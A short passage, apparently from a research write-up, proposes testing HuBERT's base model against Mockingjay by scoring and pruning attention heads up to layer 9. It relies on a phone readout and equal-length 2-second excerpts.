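HuBERT's base version would be a good next test because it has the same number of layers as Mockingjay but a different objective and a convolutional front end. Meng and colleagues' phone readout at layer 9 has an error rate below 12%, and the encoder has 108 heads up to that layer. Excerpts of 2 seconds reduce accuracy only slightly, so an experimenter could score and remove heads using recordings of equal length. This would keep differences in utterance length from distorting the grouping scores.
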